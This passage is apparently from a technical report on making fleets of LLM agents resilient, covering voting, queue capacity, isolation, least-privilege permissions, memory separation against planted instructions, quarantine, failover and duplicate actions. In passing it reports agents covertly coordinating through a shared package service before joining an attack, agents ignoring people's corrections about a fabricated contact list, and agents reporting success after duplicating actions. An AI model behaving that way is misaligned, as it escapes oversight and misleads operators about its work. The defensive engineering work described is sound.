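which gives about 1.4 for these three. This number describes how much independent evidence the judges provide and doesn't predict how often their majority is right. Buying from several companies made little difference, since the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

Voting can't correct an error when every model is wrong, and averages over pairs of models can hide how often this happens. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 tested models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs had predicted 2.1%. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right. When Chen asked 79 of these questions without the answer options, no model answered 10 of them correctly. Agents mostly do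 open-ended work, so multiple-choice tests probably make voting look safer than it is.

Even a unanimous answer can be wrong. In one case in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models gave a chemical energy per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was per gram.

### What mixing models gains

An operator can take a majority vote among copies of one model or among different models. *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. A vote among nine different models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4.1, reached 87.0% accuracy. A vote among nine answers from the best of those models reached 85.8%, and a single answer from it reached 84.8%. Mixing models accounted for about half of the gain, but the mixed vote used almost 16 times as many tokens as the single answer.

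Voting helped less or did harm in other studies. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested legal knowledge.

| Test | Models voting | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, reasoning and knowledge | 9 | 87.0% | 84.8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, judging responses | 3 | 93.3% | About 93% |
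| *Hidden Clones*, images | 17 | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

In the legal test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same answer and outvoted any that were right. In the image test, five of the 17 models came from one family and sometimes voted together, outvoting the best model.

Voting also works less well when the members differ in quality. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the majority was 2 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on easier questions and 10 points less accurate on harder ones. When Chen mixed models of similar accuracy, three different models were about 2.7 points more accurate than three answers from the best one. On another set of questions, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

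Adding weaker models can provide more independent evidence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six leading models and 93.3% for the best three. On a separate set of safety questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did best.

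Choosing models that fail differently therefore matters more than choosing different brands. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) propose a way to find such models without a graded test. They compress the responses of two models together, which shows how many text patterns the two share. Among 38 models, the number of shared failures beyond what chance would produce was about half as large for the pairs with the fewest patterns in common as for the pairs with the most. They have not yet tested whether choosing models this way improves a vote.

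Mixing different models doesn't help much if agents adopt each other's mistakes before they vote. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. For votes, Reid and colleagues recommend having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers.

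### Choosing links and instructions

Agents that discuss a question before voting can also correct each other. *ResMAS* searches for the links between agents and the instructions that make such a group most resilient when agents fail at random. Groups of 10 to 20 agents answer a question, revise their answers twice after reading those of the agents they are linked to, and then vote. In each round, every agent has the same chance of giving a random answer instead. The resilience score averages accuracy over different values of this failure rate, relative to accuracy without failures.

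More agents and more links generally raised the score. To do better with a fixed number of each, the researchers trained one model to predict whether a group would answer correctly and used its predictions to train a second model to design networks. They then rewrote each agent's instructions based on cases where its neighbours had corrected or misled it.

The method beat four competing ones in all 27 combinations of task, group size and number of links. On chess questions, it scored 0.822 with ten agents and 20 links, higher than any competing method with twenty agents and 60 links. Doubling its agents and tripling its links raised its score only to 0.823. In an example from the maths test, it gave every agent the same number of links, while a competing method connected many agents to one hub. It also told agents to look out for misleading answers. The score fell when the researchers removed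 either the new arrangement of links or the new instructions.

These random failures are the easiest kind to outvote, because they are independent and the wrong answers scatter. The agents in the main tests were also copies of one model, and the experiment doesn't cover the mistakes they would share on misleading inputs or inputs built to cause errors. A weak group can also get a high resilience score, because the score measures accuracy relative to the group's own normal level. One chess group had a resilience of 0.812 but was right only 41% of the time without failures.

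### What voting costs in headroom

Suppose a fleet can complete 100 runs a minute and receives 30 jobs a minute. Utilisation is 30% if one agent does each job and 90% if three agents do. In a simple queue with random arrivals and task lengths, the average time from arrival to completion is 1 / (1 − ρ) task lengths, where ρ is utilisation. Using three agents per job instead of one therefore raises the average time from 1.4 task lengths to 10.

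The operator can save some computation by running two agents and calling a third only if they disagree. *EMS* uses the same idea with nine models, stopping once the remaining votes can't change the result. This cut the number of models called by 35% and the tokens used by 44%, with the same average accuracy. The table applies the operator's method to three agents that each fail 10% of the time, with 30% of failures having a common cause.

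| | One run per job | Two runs, and a third if they disagree | Three runs per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 10% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Utilisation | 30% | 64% | 90% |
| Average time for one run, in task lengths | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Time to clear a ten-minute stop | 4 minutes | 18 minutes | 90 minutes |

Voting also adds delay because the system has to wait for slower agents. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) measured a system that waits for three agents with different jobs. With ten requests at a time, waiting for the slowest agent made this step 27% to 37% longer than a typical single agent's work.

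Duplicate work can speed up a system if it uses the first answer instead of a vote. Vulimiri, Godfrey and colleagues (2013), in *Low Latency via Redundancy*, calculate that sending every request to two servers changes the average time from 1 / (1 − ρ) to 1 / (2(1 − 2ρ)), where ρ is the utilisation before copying. This is faster only if ρ is below a third. For other distributions of task length, they find a limit between about 25% and 50%. Cancelling the slower copy at once would help, but *When Do Redundant Requests Reduce Latency?* (2013) shows that if cancellation takes time, it can be best to send no copies at high load. Taking the first answer also doesn't make it more likely to be correct, and with agents it may favour one that gave up early.

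Instead of having many agents vote, an operator could let one agent think for longer. According to Anchan and Sen, a large vote is more reliable than longer thinking on the same budget if the agents' shared failures are rarer than the errors that remain however long one agent thinks. In the example with a 3% common cause, voting would eventually produce fewer errors if longer thinking could not bring the error rate below 3%.

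Longer reasoning also uses up spare capacity. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), 79% of the slower, reasoned answers arrived in time when the server handled 8 requests at once, but only 1.4% did when it handled 56.

### When to buy correctness and when to buy fast recovery

Having agents vote is worth the extra computation if a wrong result would do serious harm and is hard to detect or undo, such as a decision to delete customer data. The agents should be about equally accurate and fail on different cases, and a program must be able to compare their answers. Comparing answers is easy for a yes-or-no decision but hard for code, because two correct changes may look quite different.

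Spare capacity is the better choice if the main danger is an outage or a surge, if late results are worthless, if most failures have a common cause, or if a reliable test can catch mistakes. For example, an agent that fails 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, averages 1.11 runs per job if it retries whenever the test catches a failure. This would raise utilisation from 30% to about 33%, not counting the test itself.

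Operators can also reserve voting for risky jobs. If a fifth of the jobs go to three agents each and the rest go to one agent each, utilisation is 42%, and the fleet clears the backlog from a ten-minute stop in about 7 minutes.

An operator paid for throughput has a reason to fill spare capacity with more jobs instead of using it for voting or leaving it idle. With one run per job, the fleet produces 27 correct results a minute, and three-agent voting raises this to 28.7. Using the same capacity to run 60 more jobs a minute would produce 81 correct results, but nine would be wrong, compared with one or two under voting. Recovery would be as slow as with voting, because utilisation would also be 90%.

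A fleet that runs each job several times and votes on the result can regain spare capacity by suspending the vote. After a ten-minute stop, 300 jobs are waiting. With one run per job, the fleet clears them in about 4 minutes instead of 90, but returns roughly 24 more wrong results. This works after an outage if the operator has already tested the switch and the jobs can tolerate more errors. After an attack or a false document, the operator may need the vote more than the speed.

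## What does isolating agents from one another gain and cost?

Spare agents and voting don't help much when one failure reaches every agent. Operators can limit how far a failure spreads by isolating agents, or letting them share less. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) describes five boundaries where a system can do this, such as those between an agent and its tools or between two agents. It argues that planted instructions, misused tools and corrupted memories often share a structural cause, and that a failure at one boundary can spread across others. The operator of the invented coding fleet could give agents separate queues, machines or memory, or narrower permissions.

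### Separate queues and quotas

Suppose two servers are each busy a fraction ρ = 0.8 of the time, with random arrivals and task lengths. If each has its own queue, the average time from a task's arrival to its completion is 1 / (1 − ρ) = 5 average task lengths. If both take tasks from one queue, it is 1 / (1 − ρ²), or about 2.8. Separate queues are slower because one server can stand idle while tasks wait for the other. To get the average down to 2.8 with separate queues, the operator would have to turn away a fifth of the work.

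Splitting servers into separate queues slows tasks more when the fleet is large. With forty servers at the same load, the average time from a task's arrival to its completion is still 5 task lengths if each server has its own queue, but only about 1.02 if they all share one.

In return, a flood of tasks in one queue doesn't affect the other. Suppose groups A and B can each handle 50 tasks a minute and normally receive 40. If 500 extra tasks arrive for group A at once, group B still handles its usual 40 a minute.

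| | Separate queues | One shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait in group A | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest wait in group B | Normal | 5 minutes |
| Time to clear the backlog | 50 minutes | 25 minutes |

The flood delays about 2,000 ordinary tasks whether the groups share a queue or have separate ones. With separate queues, the delayed tasks all belong to group A, and they wait twice as long on average because A cannot use B's spare capacity.

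If the extra load continues, the better design depends on its size. An extra 15 tasks a minute would overload group A if it had its own queue, but a shared queue could absorb them. An extra 30 a minute would overload the shared queue and delay every group, while separate queues would protect group B.

An operator can get most of both benefits by guaranteeing each group half of the capacity and lending whatever one group isn't using to the other. In the example, the backlog would then clear in 25 minutes and group B would barely be affected. This works less well with agents than with short requests, because a borrowed agent may be busy for an hour before the group that lent it can use it again.

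Quotas keep one agent from using up a budget that others share. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents with a pool of API credits that refills once a day. Each agent uses credits whenever they help with its own task, so the pool runs out early and even the agents that used little have to stop. Instructions to save credits may not be enough. In simulations that Reid and colleagues cite, language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted shared fisheries and pastures that they could have used sustainably. A quota enforced by software outside the agents doesn't depend on their restraint.

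Giving each group of agents its own queue and quota doesn't help when the model provider fails, because every group depends on that provider. It also doesn't stop a false statement in a shared document from reaching all the groups that read it.

### Separate machines and containers

A container is a closed-off environment on a computer in which a program has its own files and processes. If each coding agent runs in its own container, an agent that deletes the wrong folder or crashes a program does no direct harm to the others. Containers on the same machine still share its memory and processors, so running agents on separate machines also limits the damage when hardware fails.

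An agent in a container normally can't detect that other agents are competing for the same machine. Zou, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSched*, point out that if a command fails because the machine has run out of memory, the agent may not be able to identify the cause and may keep retrying, which adds to the load. The container that reports the error may not be the one that used too much memory.

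Zou and colleagues gave agents 75 tasks on one computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, after excluding tasks that the model, GLM-5.2, could not complete in the time allowed.

| How the tasks ran | Tasks completed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 64 of 75 | 3,392 seconds |
| With a fixed reservation for each task's peak needs | 75 of 75 | 6,837 seconds |
| With ToolSched | 75 of 75 | 3,254 seconds |

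Fixed reservations prevented every failure but took twice as long. Each task kept its peak memory for the whole run, even while doing something small, so on average only 13% of the memory was in use.

ToolSched keeps the containers but adds a scheduler that monitors the whole machine. Agents submit each command with an estimate of the memory, processor time and disk access it needs, and ToolSched holds the command until there is room. The agent cannot tell a delayed command from a slow one. The agents' memory estimates were off by an average of 420 megabytes, about a tenth of the machine's total. ToolSched reduced this error to 43 megabytes by comparing earlier estimates with actual use. If memory still runs out, ToolSched stops a container that has exceeded its estimate, restores its files if necessary and runs the command again. It had to restore a container for only 9 of 1,946 commands.

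The exact gains are uncertain, since Zou and colleagues tested on one small machine and have yet to publish results from repeated runs. The scheduler is also a new shared component, so if it failed, no agent could run commands.

The experiment still shows how isolation can hide a shared bottleneck. Forty containers that seem independent may all depend on one machine, one API key or one database, as several GitHub services did on 26 August. Somebody has to measure the load on these shared resources, because no agent can measure it from inside its container.

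A shared service can also let supposedly separate agents communicate, as OpenAI's software-package service did. According to *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the second message board they built there, and about 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### Permissions limited to the task

In security engineering, "least privilege" means giving a program only the permissions it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that for agents this involves separate limits covering which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, what the agent may do with it, how much data comes back and what authority the agent can pass on. A coding agent fixing a bug might be allowed to change only the files for that job, and only until the job ends.

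Narrow permissions limit what an attacker gains by misleading one agent. If each agent also has its own credential, an expired credential stops only that agent. But narrow permissions don't prevent overloads or stop an agent from making a mistake within its own job.

Permissions can also leak when one agent asks another for help, as when an email agent gets a coding agent to change code. The system that Zhan and colleagues use prevents this with the rule

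Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child) ∩ Scope(parent).

When one agent (the parent) sends a job to another (the child), the child may do only what both agents' permissions allow. The email agent therefore gains no extra permissions by asking the coding agent to do something. But a coordinator needs every permission its workers will use, which makes it a more valuable target.

Agents can also learn to use less authority than they have. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The share of runs in which it completed the task safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and errors in which it used too much authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Most of the improvement probably came from doing the tasks better, since such errors were uncommon even before training. The result suggests that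 agents can use less authority without completing fewer tasks. But the figures come from one selected training run, and Tu and Tu say such training can't replace permission checks and containers.

Enforced limits sometimes refuse an action that the agent needs, a problem this experiment doesn't measure. Suppose a permission check wrongly refuses 1% of tool calls and each refusal ends the job. A session of 25 calls, the median in *TraceLab*, would finish 78% of the time, and one of 101 calls, the average, only 36% of the time. If the agent can ask a person for approval, the job survives but has to wait. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate these systems. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

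### Separate memory with checked transfers

An agent usually keeps everything it reads in one context, so a planted instruction can influence every later step. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate separation between tasks in the agents it studied. In tasks with four tool calls, *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack succeeded 60.5% of the time if the planted instruction arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and never with the fourth.

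AgentSys gives each tool call to a temporary worker agent with its own context. The worker might read a long email and return only a date. The email never enters the main agent's context, and ordinary code checks that the answer has the expected format before the main agent sees it.

Separate memory alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.19%. The full system also checks the workers' further tool calls and cleans suspicious text, and attacks on it succeeded 0.78% of the time on a standard test. The agents completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks with the full system and 63.54% without any protection, so separate memory doesn't have to reduce the number of finished tasks.

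Wen and colleagues also argue that a shorter context helps agents make better decisions. Unprotected agents succeeded on 44% of short tasks but only 19% of long ones. But long tasks are also harder, so a cluttered context may explain only part of the difference.

Format checks are better at stopping planted instructions than false statements. If a document gives the wrong price, a worker can return that price in the correct format. The checks can also catch missing information, which often causes failures that nobody notices. Reid and colleagues give the example of one agent asking another to book a trip. If the request is ordinary text, the booking agent may assume the wrong departure airport, whereas a form with an empty airport field lets the agent see that it needs to ask.

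Separate memory also makes agents repeat work. If 40 agents each have to read 50,000 tokens of background before they can start, they use two million tokens. If one agent reads the background and the other 39 read its 2,000-token summary, they use about 128,000, but an error in the summary reaches all 39.

The operator could keep a shared memory and check what agents save in it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found that such checks generally had little effect on how well agents answered questions and chose tools. With a Llama model, however, they blocked many legitimate memories and the agent became less useful. Separate memories can still leak, because agents send private information to shared tools. An attack in *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) extracted 47% of an agent's private records with 20 triggers.

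### Cutting off a bad output that has already spread

An operator may discover a bad output only after other agents have read it. Zhan and colleagues tested ways to respond in a small smart-home service. A planner gave an assistant a device schedule with an error, and the assistant used it to answer questions and control a lamp. Another agent controlled two other devices without reading the schedule. An alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, and the table shows what happened next.

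| Response to the alert | Wrong lamp commands | Answers affected by the error | Commands from the unaffected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the assistant's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, narrower cut | 0 | 33 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule came too late because the assistant had already read it. Airlock records what each agent has read and uses this to find everything the error may have reached. In a full quarantine, it pauses all affected agents. A narrower restriction only removed the assistant's permission to control the lamp, so it could still answer people, but the error affected its answers.

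Full quarantine did no better here than stopping the whole team, because the unaffected agent was not on that team. Airlock helps more when healthy and affected work are mixed. Across the main experiments, it preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more of the healthy work than other methods that also stopped every harmful action. Its total running time stayed within 8.5% of A2A's, an existing system for connecting agents.

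Speed mattered more than precision when the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule. In those cases, simply blocking the schedule kept all 45 answers correct, while Airlock kept only 9 correct.

Airlock also depends on an alert that identifies the bad output and on all data and actions passing through its software. Zhan and colleagues didn't design it for agents that try to avoid it. Airlock could fail to record a message board hidden in a package service if agents could reach that service directly.

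### What official guidance asks for

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded the August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, although the report does not commit the government to any action. It offers a list of possible controls and leaves the choice to each organisation. For isolation, the list includes:

- a separate context for each task and each person the agent serves
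- narrower permissions each time one agent passes work to another, with a new check before every sensitive action
- limits on the number of sub-agents, their API calls and their use of other resources
- time limits on agents, and a shutdown that also stops any sub-agents they have started.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes a companion report with ten principles for managing agents. Under "least privilege", an agent gets only the access it needs for its current task, and its access changes as the task does. Developers should check permissions before each tool call, operators should require new approval for anything outside the task, and cloud companies should provide isolated environments. These environments need to limit both file and network access, because an agent that gets past one limit can use that access to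 get around the other.

Under "multi-agent stability", developers should work out how errors could spread, build up or feed back through a system. Operators should test agents together even if each has passed its own tests.

Little of this guidance is based on tests of how well isolation works. Reid and colleagues cite experiments showing that many of the failures are real, but they support most of the controls with standards and engineering advice. They recommend fault injection to find out whether a system contains a failure, makes it worse or recovers. They acknowledge a wide gap between today's simplified tests and real deployments.

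Casper and Mindermann say that the evidence for their principles varies a lot. Least privilege has a long history in computer security, while multi-agent stability is still being researched. Many of their examples, such as Anthropic's limit on how many agents can run in one session and a Tencent system that gives each agent its own operating-system kernel, come from products. These examples show that isolation is practical, but not how many failures it prevents or how much it reduces the work agents finish.

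The companion report also recommends testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. Such a test could reveal a bottleneck like the one in Zou and colleagues' experiment, where each of the 75 tasks could succeed alone but 11 failed when they all ran together.

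## When does rerouting work around a failure help?

Isolation limits how far a failure spreads, but the failed part's work still has to be done. In a failover, the system moves that work to another site, model provider, tool or agent that is still running. This can make things worse if the replacement lacks the capacity for the extra work.

### Is there room for the extra work?

If N equal sites share a load evenly and one fails, each of the others has to carry N/(N − 1) times its usual load. They can do this only if utilisation before the failure was at most

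(N − 1) / N.

Rerouting around a failed site helps only if the remaining sites have enough spare capacity to take over its work. If the sites are equal in size, they can absorb the loss of one when utilisation is at most 50% with two sites, or 75% with four. At 60% utilisation, losing one of two sites leaves the other at 120%, while losing one of four leaves the remaining three at 80%. On 6 August, GitHub's other sites were too full to take over.

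A system exactly at the limit can carry the load but can't clear the tasks that piled up before the failover. Suppose four sites can each handle 100 tasks a minute, and nobody notices for ten minutes that one has stopped. At 60% utilisation, 600 tasks are waiting, and the other three sites clear them in 10 minutes. At 70%, 700 are waiting and take 35 minutes to clear. At 75%, the backlog remains until the fourth site returns.

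The rule makes relying on two sites expensive. For years, the ride-hailing company Uber ran two regions that could each carry all of its traffic, and its processors were only about 20% busy on average. But Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues report in *Uber's Failover Architecture* (2026) that one region had to take over from the other at peak load for fewer than 20 hours a year.

Uber therefore began letting less important services run on the capacity it had reserved for failovers. If a region fails at peak load, the system stops these services to make room for critical ones, such as matching riders with drivers. It then restarts most of the stopped services within an hour, mainly on machines that normally process data in batches. This lowers the capacity Uber needs from 2 times its normal requirement to 1.3 times.

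With this design, the (N − 1)/N rule applies only to work that can't wait. If 30% of the load can pause, two sites can each run at up to 71% of capacity instead of 50%.

The design passed a real test on 26 January 2026, when one region carried the other's traffic for about 17 hours. The extra machines were ready within about eight minutes, and Uber's core trip service stayed 99.97% available. But Uber first had to find more than 4,000 cases in which an important service would fail if a less important one stopped. A fleet of agents could have similar hidden dependencies, for example if urgent security fixes need a documentation agent that the operator has classed as unimportant.

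Uber could not have relied on renting machines after a failure. It would need several hundred thousand to a million processor cores within minutes, and Bansal and colleagues say no large cloud provider can guarantee that. Providers also set quotas, and raising one can take days. A smaller fleet needs far less, but it may depend on a backup model provider that also sets quotas.

### A hundred failovers at once

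In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 conversations at once through a proxy that switched to a second model provider when the first failed. One backup they tried was a free version of Google's Gemini that allowed 15 requests a minute.

All 100 conversations moved to the same provider at the same moment. The provider accepted a few requests and rejected the rest, and the rejected clients all tried again after the same fixed delay. With a delay of two seconds, 100 clients send about 3,000 requests a minute, or 200 times the rate limit. These retries kept the limit exhausted, and the proxy eventually ran out of network connections and crashed.

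Pandey and Singh then made the clients wait longer after each failure and added up to a second of random delay. They report that this was enough to stop the crashes. However, their final test also switched the backup provider to Anthropic, because Gemini's limit was too low for 100 conversations, so the new delays may not be the only reason the crashes stopped. In a separate simulation in *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), random delays also worked better than fixed ones.

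Random delays spread requests out but don't add capacity. At 15 requests a minute, 100 requests take more than six minutes however the clients time them. These clients gave up after five attempts, or roughly half a minute, and the provider might have served 15 to 30 requests by then. An operator with a backup this small should decide in advance which jobs may use it.

A gateway can also keep a fleet down after the provider has recovered. *Failure Atlas* includes a bug report about LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that counts the requests in progress. When a request failed, the gateway didn't always subtract it from the count. After enough failures, the count reached its limit and the gateway rejected every new request, even though no requests were running.

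### What has to move with the work

A replacement needs the context of the job as well as the latest request. Pandey and Singh tested this with conversations in which the user stated a fact at the start and asked about it at the end. The first provider failed just as the user asked the question. The second provider answered correctly in 744 of 750 cases when the proxy forwarded the whole conversation, and never when the proxy forwarded only the question.

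The zero is unsurprising, since the question alone didn't contain the answer. It also may not reflect how existing gateways behave. According to the paper, clients usually send the whole conversation with each request, and gateways such as LiteLLM forward the same request to the backup. The danger is greater if only the failed provider stores the conversation.

These conversations contained only about 1 to 3 kilobytes of text. The median coding step in *TraceLab* had about 119,000 tokens of input, all of which a new provider would have to process before continuing. A coding agent would probably do better to wait out an eleven-second outage, like one that Pandey and Singh describe. For an hour-long outage, switching providers is worth reprocessing the input if the backup has enough capacity.

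An early version of the test software kept all conversations in one shared store. Almost all failovers preserved the context with 5 simultaneous conversations, but only about 28% did with 100, because the software mixed pieces of different conversations together. Every request still returned a success code. An operator who tests failover with only a few agents could miss a fault like this.

### Saved progress and repeated actions

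A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state from which a replacement agent can continue. The replacement repeats only the steps since the last checkpoint. This does little harm if those steps only read files, but repeating a payment step could charge a customer twice.

Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent but doesn't undo what it did in the outside world. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of a dishonest recipient who deliberately crashes an agent just after it transfers money. The software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the model sends the money again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. None of the 12 major agent frameworks in the paper's survey guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

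Some actions are safe to repeat, such as marking a ticket as closed. Others become safe with an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent sends with its request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the first result instead of repeating the action.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. The table shows how often leading models repeated an action by mistake after different faults.

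| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicated action |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way after the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

In the first case, the agents usually checked and saw that the action had happened. In the second, they checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. An agent that checks can't tell a slow request from a lost one, so Li proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicates unless there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive.

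When every service accepted idempotency keys, the overall share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 28% to 4%. When a program also attached the keys automatically, 99% of runs carried out every action exactly once. Without such protection, an operator may not learn about the duplicates, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

Li injected the faults on purpose, whereas Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in which an agent's own code failed after some of its actions had already taken effect. They estimate that about a quarter of the recoveries did harm, with a plausible range of 16% to 34%. Most of the confirmed cases involved online shopping. In two-thirds of the harmful recoveries, the agent repeated an action. In the others, it deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering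 the wrong product.

In a small trial with one model, keys did not detectably reduce the harm, because the model made up a new key when it repeated an action. This is more consistent with Li's results than it seems, because the few duplicates that remained in Li's results also came from missing or changed keys. Software outside the model should therefore create the key before the agent acts and save it where a replacement agent can find it. But keys would not have stopped the wrong orders, because those weren't repeats.

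### Noticing that an agent has got worse

A crashed agent stops answering, so a time limit is enough to detect it. But an agent can also have what engineers call a gray failure, where it keeps answering while its work gets worse, for instance because its memory is out of date or its provider has changed the model. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that handles gray failures on two timescales.

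The fast part protects the current task. Before an agent's output is passed on, a neighbour with the same abilities scores it three times from 0 to 1. If the median score is 0.40 or lower, or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers discuss the output and score it again. If their new scores average 0.40 or lower, they replace the output with a corrected version.

The slow part decides whether the agent should keep getting work. One bad answer proves little, so MeshHeal compares each agent with healthy neighbours that do the same type of task. It records how far each of the agent's scores falls below theirs, averages the last eight of these shortfalls and calculates

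z = (the agent's average shortfall − the healthy agents' median shortfall) / the normal spread among healthy agents.

If z reaches 1.2, two reviewers check everything the agent produces. If z reaches 2 twice in a row, the agent gets no more ordinary work. Dividing by the normal spread lets the same limits work for models whose scores vary by different amounts.

An agent that gets no work can't show that it has recovered, so MeshHeal gives it one trial task after every ten tasks and has two reviewers check the result. When z falls below 2, the agent returns to work under full review. If z is below 1.2 at a later check, the extra review ends.

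Chen and colleagues tested MeshHeal on groups of six agents, making two agents in each group faulty by replacing their model with a much weaker one. MeshHeal removed the faulty agents after an average of 8 and 12 tasks. Once the agents had their original model back, MeshHeal took about 45 tasks to return them to normal work. In a separate comparison with two faulty agents, the group answered 83.9% of questions correctly with MeshHeal and 80.7% with the best competing method, which used more than twice as many tokens.

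Returning agents slowly is cautious, but it leaves the group short of a healthy agent for much of that time. The tests measured accuracy and tokens, not throughput, so they don't show how much this would slow a busy fleet. MeshHeal also compares agents with their neighbours, so if a provider makes the same model worse for every agent, none falls behind the others and MeshHeal would probably not detect the problem.

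### Replacing agents and tools automatically

*MA-Mesh* gives each agent a proxy through which other agents check that agent's work. If an agent doesn't answer in time, or its work still fails the checks after several corrections, a separate agent creates a replacement. The comparison system was the challenger and inspector that Huang, Zhou and colleagues developed. The table shows averages over four tests of software development, tool use and science questions.

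| Injected failure | Tasks solved with MA-Mesh | Tasks solved with challenger and inspector | Affected agents that MA-Mesh detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 52% | – |
| Agents stop | 54% | 15% | 100% |
| Instructions damaged | 52% | 26% | 86% |
| Outputs damaged | 53% | 33% | 87% |
| All three | 50% | 5% | 93% |

MA-Mesh detected every agent that stopped, but missed about one in seven of those with damaged instructions or outputs. When the three failures were tested separately, its advantage was largest for stopped agents, probably because the challenger and inspector correct messages but don't replace agents. In a web development test with all three failures, MA-Mesh solved 50% of tasks, but only 4% when the researchers switched off replacement.

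These results assume that the proxies and the agent that creates replacements never fail. The tests also don't limit how many replacements can start. In a fleet that has reached its API limit, a new agent would have to wait like the others.

Rerouting around a failed tool may not need a model. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* treats tools as points in a network and gives each connection a weight. A standard algorithm then finds the route to the goal with the lowest total weight. If the payment service Stripe and the email system both fail, the router sets the weights for using them to infinity and recalculates. The new route uses another payment service, Razorpay, and sends a text message instead of an email. The router calls the model to decide what to do only if no route is left or a request looks risky.

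In all 19 scenarios, the router reached an acceptable result, using 9 model calls in total. An agent that reasoned about every step did equally well but needed 123 calls. A workflow with fixed fallbacks failed three times without reporting an error. In one of these cases, a customer received a refund but no notification.

The tools and the model were simulated, however, and a person had to draw the map for each type of work. Each tool either worked or failed completely. The system would probably keep routing work through a tool that answered promptly with wrong data.

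*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents keep communicating when some of them fail. Eight agents in a ring each held part of the information needed to answer a set of questions. Every two minutes, the researchers stopped three of them and later let them rejoin. With each of four communication protocols, the ring recovered in about 8 seconds, including a fixed two-second restart delay. After recovery, the agents found answers at 81% to 99% of their earlier rate, depending on the protocol.

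The test was meant to show whether messages still got through, so it counted answers generously, and these percentages do not measure correct answers. Even before the failures, the agents found answers to only about 15% of the questions. The second measurement began after recovery, so it doesn't show how much the other five agents achieved alone. Du and colleagues attribute the best result partly to requests that are safe to repeat and to connections that don't depend on a stored session, which let a restarted agent continue at once.

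### When rerouting makes things worse

Rerouting can overload a provider even when the system has enough total capacity. Suppose forty agents send 80 requests a minute, split evenly between two providers that can each handle 60. Provider A slows down briefly, and every agent switches to provider B, which now receives 133% of the load it can handle. B slows down while A, now idle, recovers, so all the agents switch back. The load can keep swinging between the providers, although an even split would use only 67% of their capacity.

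Forty agents using the tool router could all swing back and forth between routes together, because they would calculate the same best route from the same data. The paper suggests that agents could warn each other about failed tools. Each agent would then not have to discover the failure itself, but the warning could also make them all switch at the same moment. To prevent these swings, the paper proposes waiting before using a recovered tool again and then returning work to it gradually, but it didn't test either measure.

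Moving only part of the load also helps. If a quarter of A's requests move to B, B's utilisation rises from 67% to 83%, and there is time to see how B performs. Uber moves traffic in groups of cities and checks that the system is stable before it moves the next group.

A false alarm can take healthy agents out of service. When Chen and colleagues replaced MeshHeal's comparison between neighbours with a fixed score limit, the system removed all four healthy agents along with the two faulty ones, leaving none to do the work. The same limit caused no false alarms with a different pair of models, so testing on that pair alone would not have revealed the problem.

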